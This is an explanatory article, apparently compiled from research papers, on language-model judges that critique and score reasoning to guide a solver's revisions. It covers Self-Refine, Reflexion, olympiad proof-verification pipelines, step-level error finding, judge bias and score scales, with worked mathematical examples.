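# Language model judges that guide the self-correction of reasoning with critiques and scores

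## The loop of answering, judging and revising

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next, and it writes one piece at a time. A language model judge is such a model used to read a question and an answer and write an assessment of the answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers adopted judges because human grading does not scale. In judge-guided self-correction, the model that wrote the answer receives the assessment and revises its answer. The judge then assesses the revision, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met.

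A small word problem shows the whole loop. Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. How much money is left? The model answering the question, called the solver, writes two steps. Step 1: a bagel costs 3 dollars, so Olivia spends 3 dollars. Step 2: 23 − 3 = 20, so 20 dollars are left. The subtraction is correct, but the amount spent is wrong. The judge reads the problem and the attempt and writes a critique, which explains what is wrong and how to fix it: "Step 1 uses the price of one bagel, but Olivia buys five. Multiply the price by five before subtracting." The judge also gives a score, a number that rates the quality of the answer, such as 2 out of 10. The solver uses the critique to write a new attempt: five bagels cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars, and 23 − 15 = 8, so 8 dollars are left. The judge finds no errors in this attempt and gives it 10 out of 10, and the loop ends.

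As a procedure, with *x* for the problem and *y* for an answer, the loop looks like this.

Inputs: the problem *x*, a solver, a judge, a pass mark and a limit on the number of rounds.

1. The solver reads *x* and writes a first answer *y*₀. Set *t* = 0.
2. The judge reads *x* and *y*ₜ, writes a critique *c*ₜ and gives a score *s*ₜ.
3. If *s*ₜ reaches the pass mark, or *t* has reached the limit, stop and output *y*ₜ.
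4. Otherwise the solver reads *x*, *y*ₜ and *c*ₜ and writes *y*ₜ₊₁. Add 1 to *t* and return to step 2.

Output: the last answer written.

A round is one pass of judging followed by one revision, so the bagel problem took one round and a final check. Neither the solver nor the judge is given the correct answer, 8 dollars. Researchers call this answer the ground truth and use it to measure how well the solver and judge did, but a person with a real question does not have it, so the decision to stop depends on the judge's opinion. A judge that accepts a wrong answer (a false acceptance) ends the loop too early, and one that rejects a right answer (a false alarm) may lead the solver to abandon it.

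### Origins and present use

Two papers of March 2023 gave the loop its present form. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with a separate prompt for each step. The examples in the prompts steered the model towards feedback that was "actionable", meaning that it proposed a concrete change, and "specific", meaning that it identified the words to be changed. Each revision prompt included all earlier drafts and feedback, to discourage the model from repeating mistakes. The loop ran for at most four rounds and normally returned the last draft. The exception was the task of inventing acronyms, where a revision could improve one quality and worsen another. In one case, the model rated four successive drafts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, and the program kept one of the two with the highest total.

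*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three components. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model uses the attempt and its score to write a lesson. The lessons go into a memory, which usually holds the latest one to three, and the Actor tries again until the Evaluator passes the result. The Evaluator can be a language model, a hand-written rule, a set of test cases for a program, or a comparison with the correct answer. Shinn and colleagues used this comparison for a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, so the Evaluator detected every failure. On these questions, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with written lessons than when the Actor saw only its previous attempt.

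Shinn and colleagues call their method verbal reinforcement, by analogy with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can be a judge's score or the result of checking a final answer against the ground truth. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits the second method with driving open-source progress in mathematical reasoning. The loop of critique and revision does not change the weights, so anything the solver gets from a critique lasts only as long as its prompt.

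Other researchers soon reported that models did not reliably correct their own reasoning unaided, and by 2024 some had turned to separate critics. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) use an actor model for reasoning and refinement and a second model trained to critique the actor's work. One of their examples asks how many positive integers *x* make *x*² + 4*x* + 4 less than 20. The actor rewrites the condition as (*x* + 2)² < 16 and answers 5. The critic accepts the first step but marks the second as wrong because the bound should still be 20, and the actor then reaches the correct answer, 2. The bound of 16 would have left only *x* = 1, so the first attempt also contained a later error, but identifying the earliest one was enough because the actor rewrote everything after it.

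Ordinary software frameworks now include such loops. Spring AI's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide for Java programmers, provides code in which a judge rates each answer from 1 to 4 and writes feedback. The program retries until an answer reaches the pass mark. If the retries run out first, it returns the last answer anyway. The sample set-up requires a 4, allows 15 retries and uses different models to answer and to judge. The developers still label the underlying feature experimental.

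Agents for mathematical research also increasingly work by repeated proof generation, critique and revision, according to *Turing Agent* (2026). Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares one of them, Rethlas, to "one mathematician and a referee". On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas reached a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped develop Rethlas and selected the cases, and Rethlas also looks up known theorems, so the comparison does not show how much the referee contributed. In *Bolzano* (2026), an open-source system, several solvers work in parallel, and only the judge, another language model without tools, may update the shared research notes. A person or a formal proof checker must still verify the mathematics in those notes.

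### Telling right from wrong, and saying what to change

The judge must decide whether an answer contains an error and tell the solver what to do about it, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Xi and colleagues measured the two abilities separately, with GPT-4o as the judge and a small Llama 3 model as the solver. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the judge told right from wrong in 91.5% of cases, and its feedback led the solver to correct 59.7% of wrong answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge was nearly as accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of wrong answers corrected fell to 30.9%. The solver may account for part of that drop, since even good feedback doesn't help if the solver cannot carry it out.

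Self-Refine failed at mathematics mostly because the models judged their own answers badly. On word problems, the loop left GPT-3.5 unchanged at 64.1% and moved ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the researchers indicated which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 rose to 68.9% and ChatGPT to 76.2%. The advice in the feedback was often wrong too. Among 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation that Madaan and colleagues examined, the feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% and proposed an unsuitable repair in 61%. The solver misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

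The demonstration in Spring AI's guide unintentionally shows that a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A toy weather tool supplies made-up temperatures for Paris, and the judge rejects −255 °C as physically impossible. It is right to reject the figure, but absolute zero is about −273 °C, so the temperature is physically possible. On the second attempt, the tool returns 15 °C and the judge accepts it as realistic, although that number is also made up.

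### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback can come from the model that wrote the answer, another model, a tool or a reference answer. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the solver has only its own earlier answer to work from, and Self-Refine is the standard example.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and mark solutions as correct or incorrect. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts minus the share among all the solver's answers. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept producing fresh answers until the judge accepted one. The gain was smallest when a model judged itself and largest when the solver and judge came from different model families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the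 solver's. The study covers only choosing among answers, without critique or revision. For revision, the evidence in favour of a separate critic is more mixed. Xi and colleagues trained one actor to correct itself and gave another a critic. The actor with the critic scored 63.3% on GSM8K, against 60.1% for the self-correcting actor, but the two were level on MATH, at 24.3% and 24.2%. When each system had five attempts at a MATH problem, the one with the critic did better. At least one of its attempts was correct on 47.4% of problems, against 41.7%, and a majority vote over the five was correct on 30.7%, against 26.1%.

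A tool or a reference answer provides external feedback, which is information that the solver could not have produced from its own answer alone. You et al. list code interpreters, theorem provers and search engines among the tools that judges now use. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with feedback from a program that always judged correctly, using arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning tasks. Self-criticism made results worse in almost every domain, largely because GPT-4 kept rejecting valid solutions. The program's feedback made results much better, and its level of detail hardly mattered. Most of the improvement remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same prompt again until the program accepted a solution.

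### Is checking easier than solving?

Using the same model as both solver and judge, with a different prompt for each role, seems odd because it is unclear why a model that can detect a mistake would make it.

The usual argument for this loop is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The Spring AI guide states without qualification that evaluation is "fundamentally easier than generation". *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that someone solving a reasoning problem has to discover a whole chain of consistent deductions, while a checker only has to confirm that each step of a proposed chain holds. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has clear examples. Finding a way to colour a large map with few colours so that no neighbours match may take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires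 looking at each border once.

With plain facts, too, models can learn to judge an answer before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it unprompted, though with further training their ability to name it usually caught up. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a judge in that state would pass an outdated answer.

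Stechly and colleagues object that complexity theory is irrelevant here because it describes the work an algorithm must do. If a language model answers by approximate retrieval from its training text, it doesn't search when it solves a problem or inspect borders when it checks an answer. Their GPT-4 results fit this view, as does the finding by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* that models of the time were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at giving a first one. Retrieval describes newer models less convincingly, since they work through a problem at length.

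The kind of question also matters. Lu and colleagues found that judging helped most in mathematics, logic and Sudoku, and less where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Checking can even be harder than answering when a question has very many correct answers, because the solver needs only one of them but the judge must tell the acceptable from the nearly acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger even though its exact edge can be hard to draw.

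Olympiad proofs are a severe test for a judge because nobody can check one at a glance. Pandit and colleagues paid experts to mark 1,860 steps in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then had each model mark its own steps. On most problems, a model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving, which the researchers take as a sign that verifying tends to be easier. Beating the solving score is a low bar, because a judge that passes every step agrees with the experts on all the sound steps and none of the faulty ones, so its marking score equals its solving score. The weaker judges in the study came close to passing every step. GPT-5 did much better, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across sound and faulty steps. The ranking of judges roughly followed their ability to solve such problems, so some of that ability seems necessary for checking. *Variation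 in Verification* (2025) reports that better solvers' errors are harder to detect.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed a wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. So the models could correct these errors but mostly did not when the errors appeared to be their own. Tsui attributes this gap to the training data, in which writers almost never stop to correct themselves, and found that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of it. But Tsui had planted those errors. When models saw mistakes they had really made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may well be unable to detect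 the rest, whoever appears to have made them.

Reasoning models, which are trained on long solutions that often reconsider earlier steps, behave differently. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers. The researchers suggest that these models had already done the useful checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These counts don't show that the checking was useful, because a model may write "let me check" and check badly.

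## How a judge examines reasoning and writes a critique

A judge's prompt normally contains the problem, the solver's attempt and instructions for assessing it. It may also include a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with marks for each. You et al. write this as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the attempt, *C* is the material supplied with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. Beyond *x* and *C*, such a judge can use only what it learned in training. Judges with tools can also look for missing evidence before they decide.

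A complete critique locates the error, explains why it is an error, proposes a repair and gives a verdict on the answer. The critique in the bagel example did the first three, and the score of 2 out of 10 served as the verdict. Many judges leave out the repair. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the judge to read a proof from the beginning, stop at the first faulty step, quote it, explain the fault and declare the proof correct or incorrect. Stopping there saves work, since later steps often depend on the faulty one. But if the proof contains a second, unrelated mistake, the judge won't report it until a later round.

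### A pipeline for olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, use a judge that keeps checking after it finds an error. They tested it on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students in which every answer must be a proof. One model plays every role, under different prompts:

1. The solver writes a proof. If it cannot find a complete one, it must present partial results and not hide the gaps.
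2. The solver reviews and improves its own work.
3. The verifier checks the proof and writes a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The solver revises the proof in light of the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. After enough rounds, the pipeline accepts or rejects the proof.

The second step is there because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) to think about one prompt, and its first attempts nearly always reached this limit.

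The bug report begins with a verdict and a list of findings, followed by a log of every step. Each finding quotes the faulty passage and describes the problem. The prompt forbids the verifier from correcting errors or filling gaps, so the report contains no fixes, unlike the feedback in Self-Refine.

The verifier must classify each problem as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. One example in the prompt is the inference from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* to *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*, which fails for 3 > 2 and 5 > 1, because −2 is not greater than 1. The verifier skips later steps that rely on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as other cases. A justification gap is an incomplete argument for a conclusion that may be true. The verifier assumes the conclusion is true and checks the following steps, so one report can cover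 many faults. The classification also helps the solver judge how much to change, since a gap may need only a fuller explanation.

If the solver disagrees with a complaint, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that it is harder to misread. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, because one check may catch an error that another missed.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. None of the three models solved the sixth, which was about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempt relied on the false claim that every tile lies wholly on one side of the uncovered squares. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had scored the same three models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each chose the best of its own 32 attempts. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Huang and Yang repeated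 the whole procedure to obtain a correct solution. MathArena's own test of the pipeline on a university contest is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it.

Neither result shows how good the verifier is, and Huang and Yang did not measure it. They report only their impressions that it seldom misses critical errors, that the critical errors it reports almost always need some revision, and that some of the gaps it reports are trivial. Part of the improvement may come from the extra thinking that the solver does in steps 2 and 5.

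### Finding an error and repairing it

The pipeline depends on the verifier to find errors and on the solver to repair them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models at the time were much worse at finding errors than at repairing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. For four of the five, at least three non-experts marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. Models then had to identify the first mistake or report that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right in only 52.9% of cases.

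To test repair separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its own solution. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and continued from there. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random locations. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became correct.

| Puzzle | True location | Random location |
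|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Knowing the location of the mistake clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates the result. Even with the exact location, PaLM 2 failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers in every task, and it made up to 11.4% of the correct answers wrong. But it received no explanation of the mistake, so a full critique might have worked better.

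### Judging each step or the whole solution

Tyen and colleagues also compared ways of asking a model to find the mistake in a solution. GPT-4 was right in 39.8% of cases when it read the whole solution and answered at once, and in 52.9% when it answered a separate question about each step. When it reasoned about each step before answering, it was right in only 43.4%. Across the models, separate questions also produced more false alarms on solutions without a mistake. The researchers suggest that each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects each sound step with an independent probability of 5%, a correct solution of ten steps passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

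Judging steps separately works better with reasoning models. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested several on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the first faulty paragraph. Judges are scored by F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds that paragraph and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A judge that passes every solution or rejects every solution scores 0. QwQ-32B, an open model, scored 74.5 when it read each solution in one pass and 79.3 when it judged the steps one by one. The solutions had 7.56 steps on average, so the second method takes several times as much compute. But eight passes over the whole solution with a majority vote, which take a similar amount of compute, reached only 76.8. Voting on each step raised the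 score to 82.0. On the easy problems of GSM8K, however, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 83.9 to 80.3 when it judged steps separately, perhaps because of false alarms.

By 2026, models could often find the first error in a difficult proof. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to either name the first faulty step in a proof or pass the proof as correct. It was right for 72.3% of 350 olympiad proofs and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2023 test, which used different material, but the word sorting in that test is far easier than proving theorems.

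FaithSieve raised these figures to 81.4% and 84.5% by dividing the proofs more finely. A written step often contains several smaller moves, so the model separates them and records what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each one. It then rates how suspicious each move is, from 0 to 1. The system focuses on the earliest move rated above 0.6 and a few before it, and turns each into a precise claim. Where possible, it checks the claim in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

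The moves have to be small because a powerful prover may be able to prove a large one even when the solver's argument for it is wrong. If the solver argues from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a formal proof that *a* implies *c* does not show that either part of the argument was sound. The translation into Lean can also change the claim, for example by dropping an assumption. FaithSieve therefore rates how well each translation preserves the assumptions and the conclusion, and relies on Lean's result only when the rating is high enough.

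### Longer critiques

A judge can look at every step and still do little more than repeat the solver's reasoning. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in the critiques of existing models and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to check each step in more than one way. A larger model wrote the training examples. It critiqued each step, wrote a second critique that tried another method or looked for flaws in the first, and then merged the two. The researchers kept only the solutions for which every final verdict agreed with human labels, about 4,500. The first critiques had wrongly approved 565 of the 4,100 faulty steps in these solutions. The researchers trained the small model on the examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct judgment and 0 otherwise. Its average F1 over six sets of problems rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after the first stage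 and to 67.1 after the second, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o.

DeepCritic's feedback also helped the solver, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 74.0% to 77.2% after revision. With feedback from the untrained model, accuracy fell to 72.2% because the revisions changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Feedback from a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size raised accuracy the most, to 80.0%, but the solver may have only copied its answers, since this judge often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and worked out the correct answer in its critique. Huang and Yang's ban on corrections guards against such copying.

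Yang and colleagues' main example is less persuasive than they intended, because DeepCritic rejects a step whose conclusion is true. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the first integer is *x*, the sum is 4*x* + 12. The solver sets this equal to *y*² and concludes that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 are both divisible by 4. The untrained model accepts this step in a short critique. DeepCritic's critique is longer and more convincing, but wrong. It substitutes *y* = 2*k*, obtains *x* = *k*² − 3 and rejects the step on the grounds that *y* only has to be even. The researchers also count the step as an error. But since *x* is even, *k* must be odd, so *y* − 2 = 2(*k* − 1) and *y* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1) are both multiples of 4. At worst, the solver left a gap in the justification by not mentioning that *x* is even.

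### Bias in step ratings

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan et al., 2025) uses one model of 1.5 billion parameters as both solver and judge. After each step of a solution, the model writes a short justification and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. In training, it earns one reward if the final answer is correct and another if its score for that answer is accurate. Adding the second reward raised the share of wrong final answers that the model flagged from 21.2% to 42.6%. The critiques did not improve average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, which was 48.4% with them and 48.5% when a different prompt switched them off.

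The model's F1 on individual steps was 67.4. This figure is uncertain because GPT-5-mini supplied the labels, and *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini rates steps too strictly. In that study, GPT-5-mini rated 594,690 steps from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions with human labels that Yang and colleagues had also used. It passed 83.1% of the steps, while the human annotators passed 91.3%. In a closer analysis, its pass rate was 14.6 percentage points too low for calculations and 11.9 points too low for steps that verify earlier work. It also became stricter as solutions went on. It was slightly lenient in the first fifth, but in the last fifth it passed 59.9% of steps, compared with 92.1% for the annotators. A solver that receives such ratings for a long, correct solution is likely to get most of its false alarms near the end.

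LUCID corrects the bias by describing it in the prompt. The prompt gives the rater its own pass rate and the true one, lists the kinds of step that it underrates, and instructs it to be less strict with them. On a fresh set of 1,000 steps, the gap between GPT-5-mini and the annotators shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, though passing every step would have scored 91.6%. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing scores 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The feedback made GPT-5-mini more lenient but hardly improved its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones.

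The labels may partly explain these low scores. PRM800K's annotators could also rate a step as neutral if it was not wrong but made no progress. A judge that looks only for mistakes would pass neutral steps, which Murugaboopathy and colleagues count as unsound, whereas Yang and colleagues count them as correct.

### Rubrics for a single answer

A general rubric, with criteria such as accuracy and clarity, may miss what is wrong with a particular answer. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a new rubric for each question and answer, with 8.4 criteria on average and a description of what earns each mark from 0 to 5. For each criterion in turn, a second model writes a score, a reason for it, a suggestion and a revised answer. The suggestion must describe a specific edit, such as adding a step before the conclusion to apply the condition that a quantity cannot be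 negative. Human raters gave these rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for a fixed list of nine criteria.

The revisions improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Without special training, the same base model improved 69.5% under the same criteria, so the training added little. Reasons and suggestions seem to work only in combination. In a test with a smaller model, 73.5% of answers improved when the model wrote both, compared with 60.5% without reasons, 61.6% without suggestions and 62.4% with neither. All these figures depend on GPT-5, which wrote the training examples and scored the revisions, one criterion at a time. An answer could count as improved because it was clearer, so the results do not measure how many wrong answers became correct.

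### What the judge needs to see

Sometimes the judge cannot find an error because the evidence is not in its prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

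Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho found that giving judges the evidence affected accuracy more than the choice of judge did. They tested three judges on checking claims against documents, and the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims passed, was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them.

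With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms by about a seventh. A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer but hurt on news summaries. Giving the judge the news article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, presumably because the judge treated harmless differences as errors. The researchers had tried to predict many of their results from a theory of control systems, but only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar set in advance, so the measurements are better supported than the theory.

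Acting on a poorly informed critique can be worse than having no critique. Kumar and colleagues had two open models write responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After one revision, the responses met 70% with guidance from a judge that saw only the response, 87% when the models were simply told to revise, and 90% when they had an exact list of the failed requirements. Few real judges would see nothing of the task, but the damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request without the requirements, which can easily happen when a developer puts the requirements in separate instructions. On arithmetic problems, where the judge saw the working but not the question, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

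## How a judge turns an assessment into a number

The solver can act on a critique, but the program that runs the loop needs a number to compare with the pass mark. The program also uses scores to choose which draft to return, as Self-Refine did with acronyms, and to rank answers that the solver wrote in parallel.

### A pass mark of 8 out of 10

Judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale, which makes a pass mark hard to set. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 models rated a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred answers often scored above 8, and Qwen2.5 and Selene-1, two of the larger judges, gave even the rejected answers between 7 and 8 on average. The researchers suggest that most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone. Judges in the JETTS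 benchmark were also lenient with single answers.

Suppose that such a judge rates 100 answers, of which 60 are correct.

| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 |

With a pass mark of 8, the loop accepts all 60 correct answers but also 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so only 10 answers go back to the solver. A pass mark of 9 sends back 30 wrong answers but also 20 correct ones, which the solver may then make wrong.

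A judge's score can easily vary by the one point that separates these two outcomes. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

A pass mark that suits one judge may not suit another. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that, on research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS models used most of a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models scored most solutions close to 10. Judges can also be too harsh. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four models rate reference solutions to mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 5. Gemma 3 gave them an average of only 2.90 with a plain prompt, although its scores under other prompts were in line with the other judges' scores.

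### Forms of score

A pass-or-fail verdict, as in Huang and Yang's pipeline, is enough to decide when to stop revising. It cannot show which of two failed drafts is better unless the program repeats the check and counts the passes. A three-level scale adds partial credit, and some proof graders use 0, 0.5 and 1.

Longer scales let a judge make finer distinctions. When Girrbach and colleagues moved a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale, the share of pairs with tied scores fell from 42.5% to 27.1%. The judge scored the preferred answer higher in 61.2% of pairs, up from 50.1%, but it also scored the rejected answer higher in 11.7%, up from 7.4%, so some of the new distinctions were wrong. When a scale gets too long, judges leave many of its numbers unused. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 used only about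 20 different values on a 0–100 scale.

A judge can also produce finer scores by rating several criteria and adding up the marks. For mathematics, Mehrabi and colleagues used the correctness of the answer, the validity of the reasoning and the completeness of the solution. But a plain sum can hide a fatal fault. A solution marked 1, 5 and 5 has the same total as one marked 5, 3 and 3, even though only the second has the right answer. Mehrabi and colleagues avoided this problem by having the judge give a separate overall score.

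In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one. An answer's score is the number of comparisons it wins. Comparing every pair among *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, which is 6 for four answers and 45 for ten.

Asking the judge several times makes any of these scores steadier. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averages 64 ratings of each solution in one experiment. In one of their setups, Mehrabi and colleagues take three ratings and keep the most common one, or the average if all three differ.

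### Weighting each number by its probability

Repeated ratings are a slow way to estimate something that the model has already computed. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to every number it could write. The probability-weighted score is the sum of each possible number times its probability:

*s* = Σ *y* · *p*(*y*)

Suppose a judge rates two answers on a 1–10 scale, and all the probability falls on 7, 8 and 9.

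| | *p*(7) | *p*(8) | *p*(9) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 2.1 + 4.8 + 0.9 = 7.8 |

The most likely score is 8 for both answers, but the weighted score separates them.

Girrbach and colleagues found that weighting helped most of the judges they tested. Across ten benchmarks, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with the reference preferences from 76% of pairs to 80%, with ties broken at random. Llama also ranked 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and weighting raised the rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking from 0.30 to 0.45, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Qwen3 14B, however, weighting lowered the agreement from 74% to 64% and the rank correlation from 0.40 to −0.15. Qwen3 14B reached 78% agreement when the researchers instead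 asked it whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

Both methods require the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The judges in these tests had to write the rating or the "yes" immediately, whereas a judge in a revision loop usually writes a critique first. After a long argument that an answer is wrong, nearly all the probability may fall on one number, so weighting would change the score little.

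### The same answers on different scales

It seems natural to assume that 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 express the same judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this by having GPT-5-mini rate the same answers, which it had also written, on 13 scales. The prompt changed only in the lowest and highest permitted scores. The researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100 with the formula

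normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The table shows the average normalized score on four of the scales. The last column gives the share of answers whose score differed by more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale, averaged over the other 12 scales.

| Test | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | 0.74–1.48 | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 7.3% |
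| AIME (harder mathematics) | 70.7 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 14.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 11.8% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 9.9% |
| WildBench (open-ended requests) | 85.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 23.1% |
| WritingBench (writing) | 89.9 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 20.7% |

Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0–5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points, so it cannot explain the last column. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Scores moved by more than 20 points in 3.6% of cases for mathematics, science and code, and in 7.9% for the more open-ended tasks. A drop that large would take a perfect score below a pass mark of 80. The mathematics results probably understate the problem for a revision loop, because the judge in this study also saw the reference answers.

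Much of the effect arises because the judge tends to write familiar numbers. On the 0–5 scale, 78.9% of all ratings were 5. When the researchers changed the scale to 6.2–7.2, the judge rarely used the new maximum and wrote 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which normalizes to 80 out of 100. An unusual maximum did no harm if the judge used it or if a familiar number was close enough to it, as on the 1.3–2.04 scale, where 2.0 normalizes to about 95.

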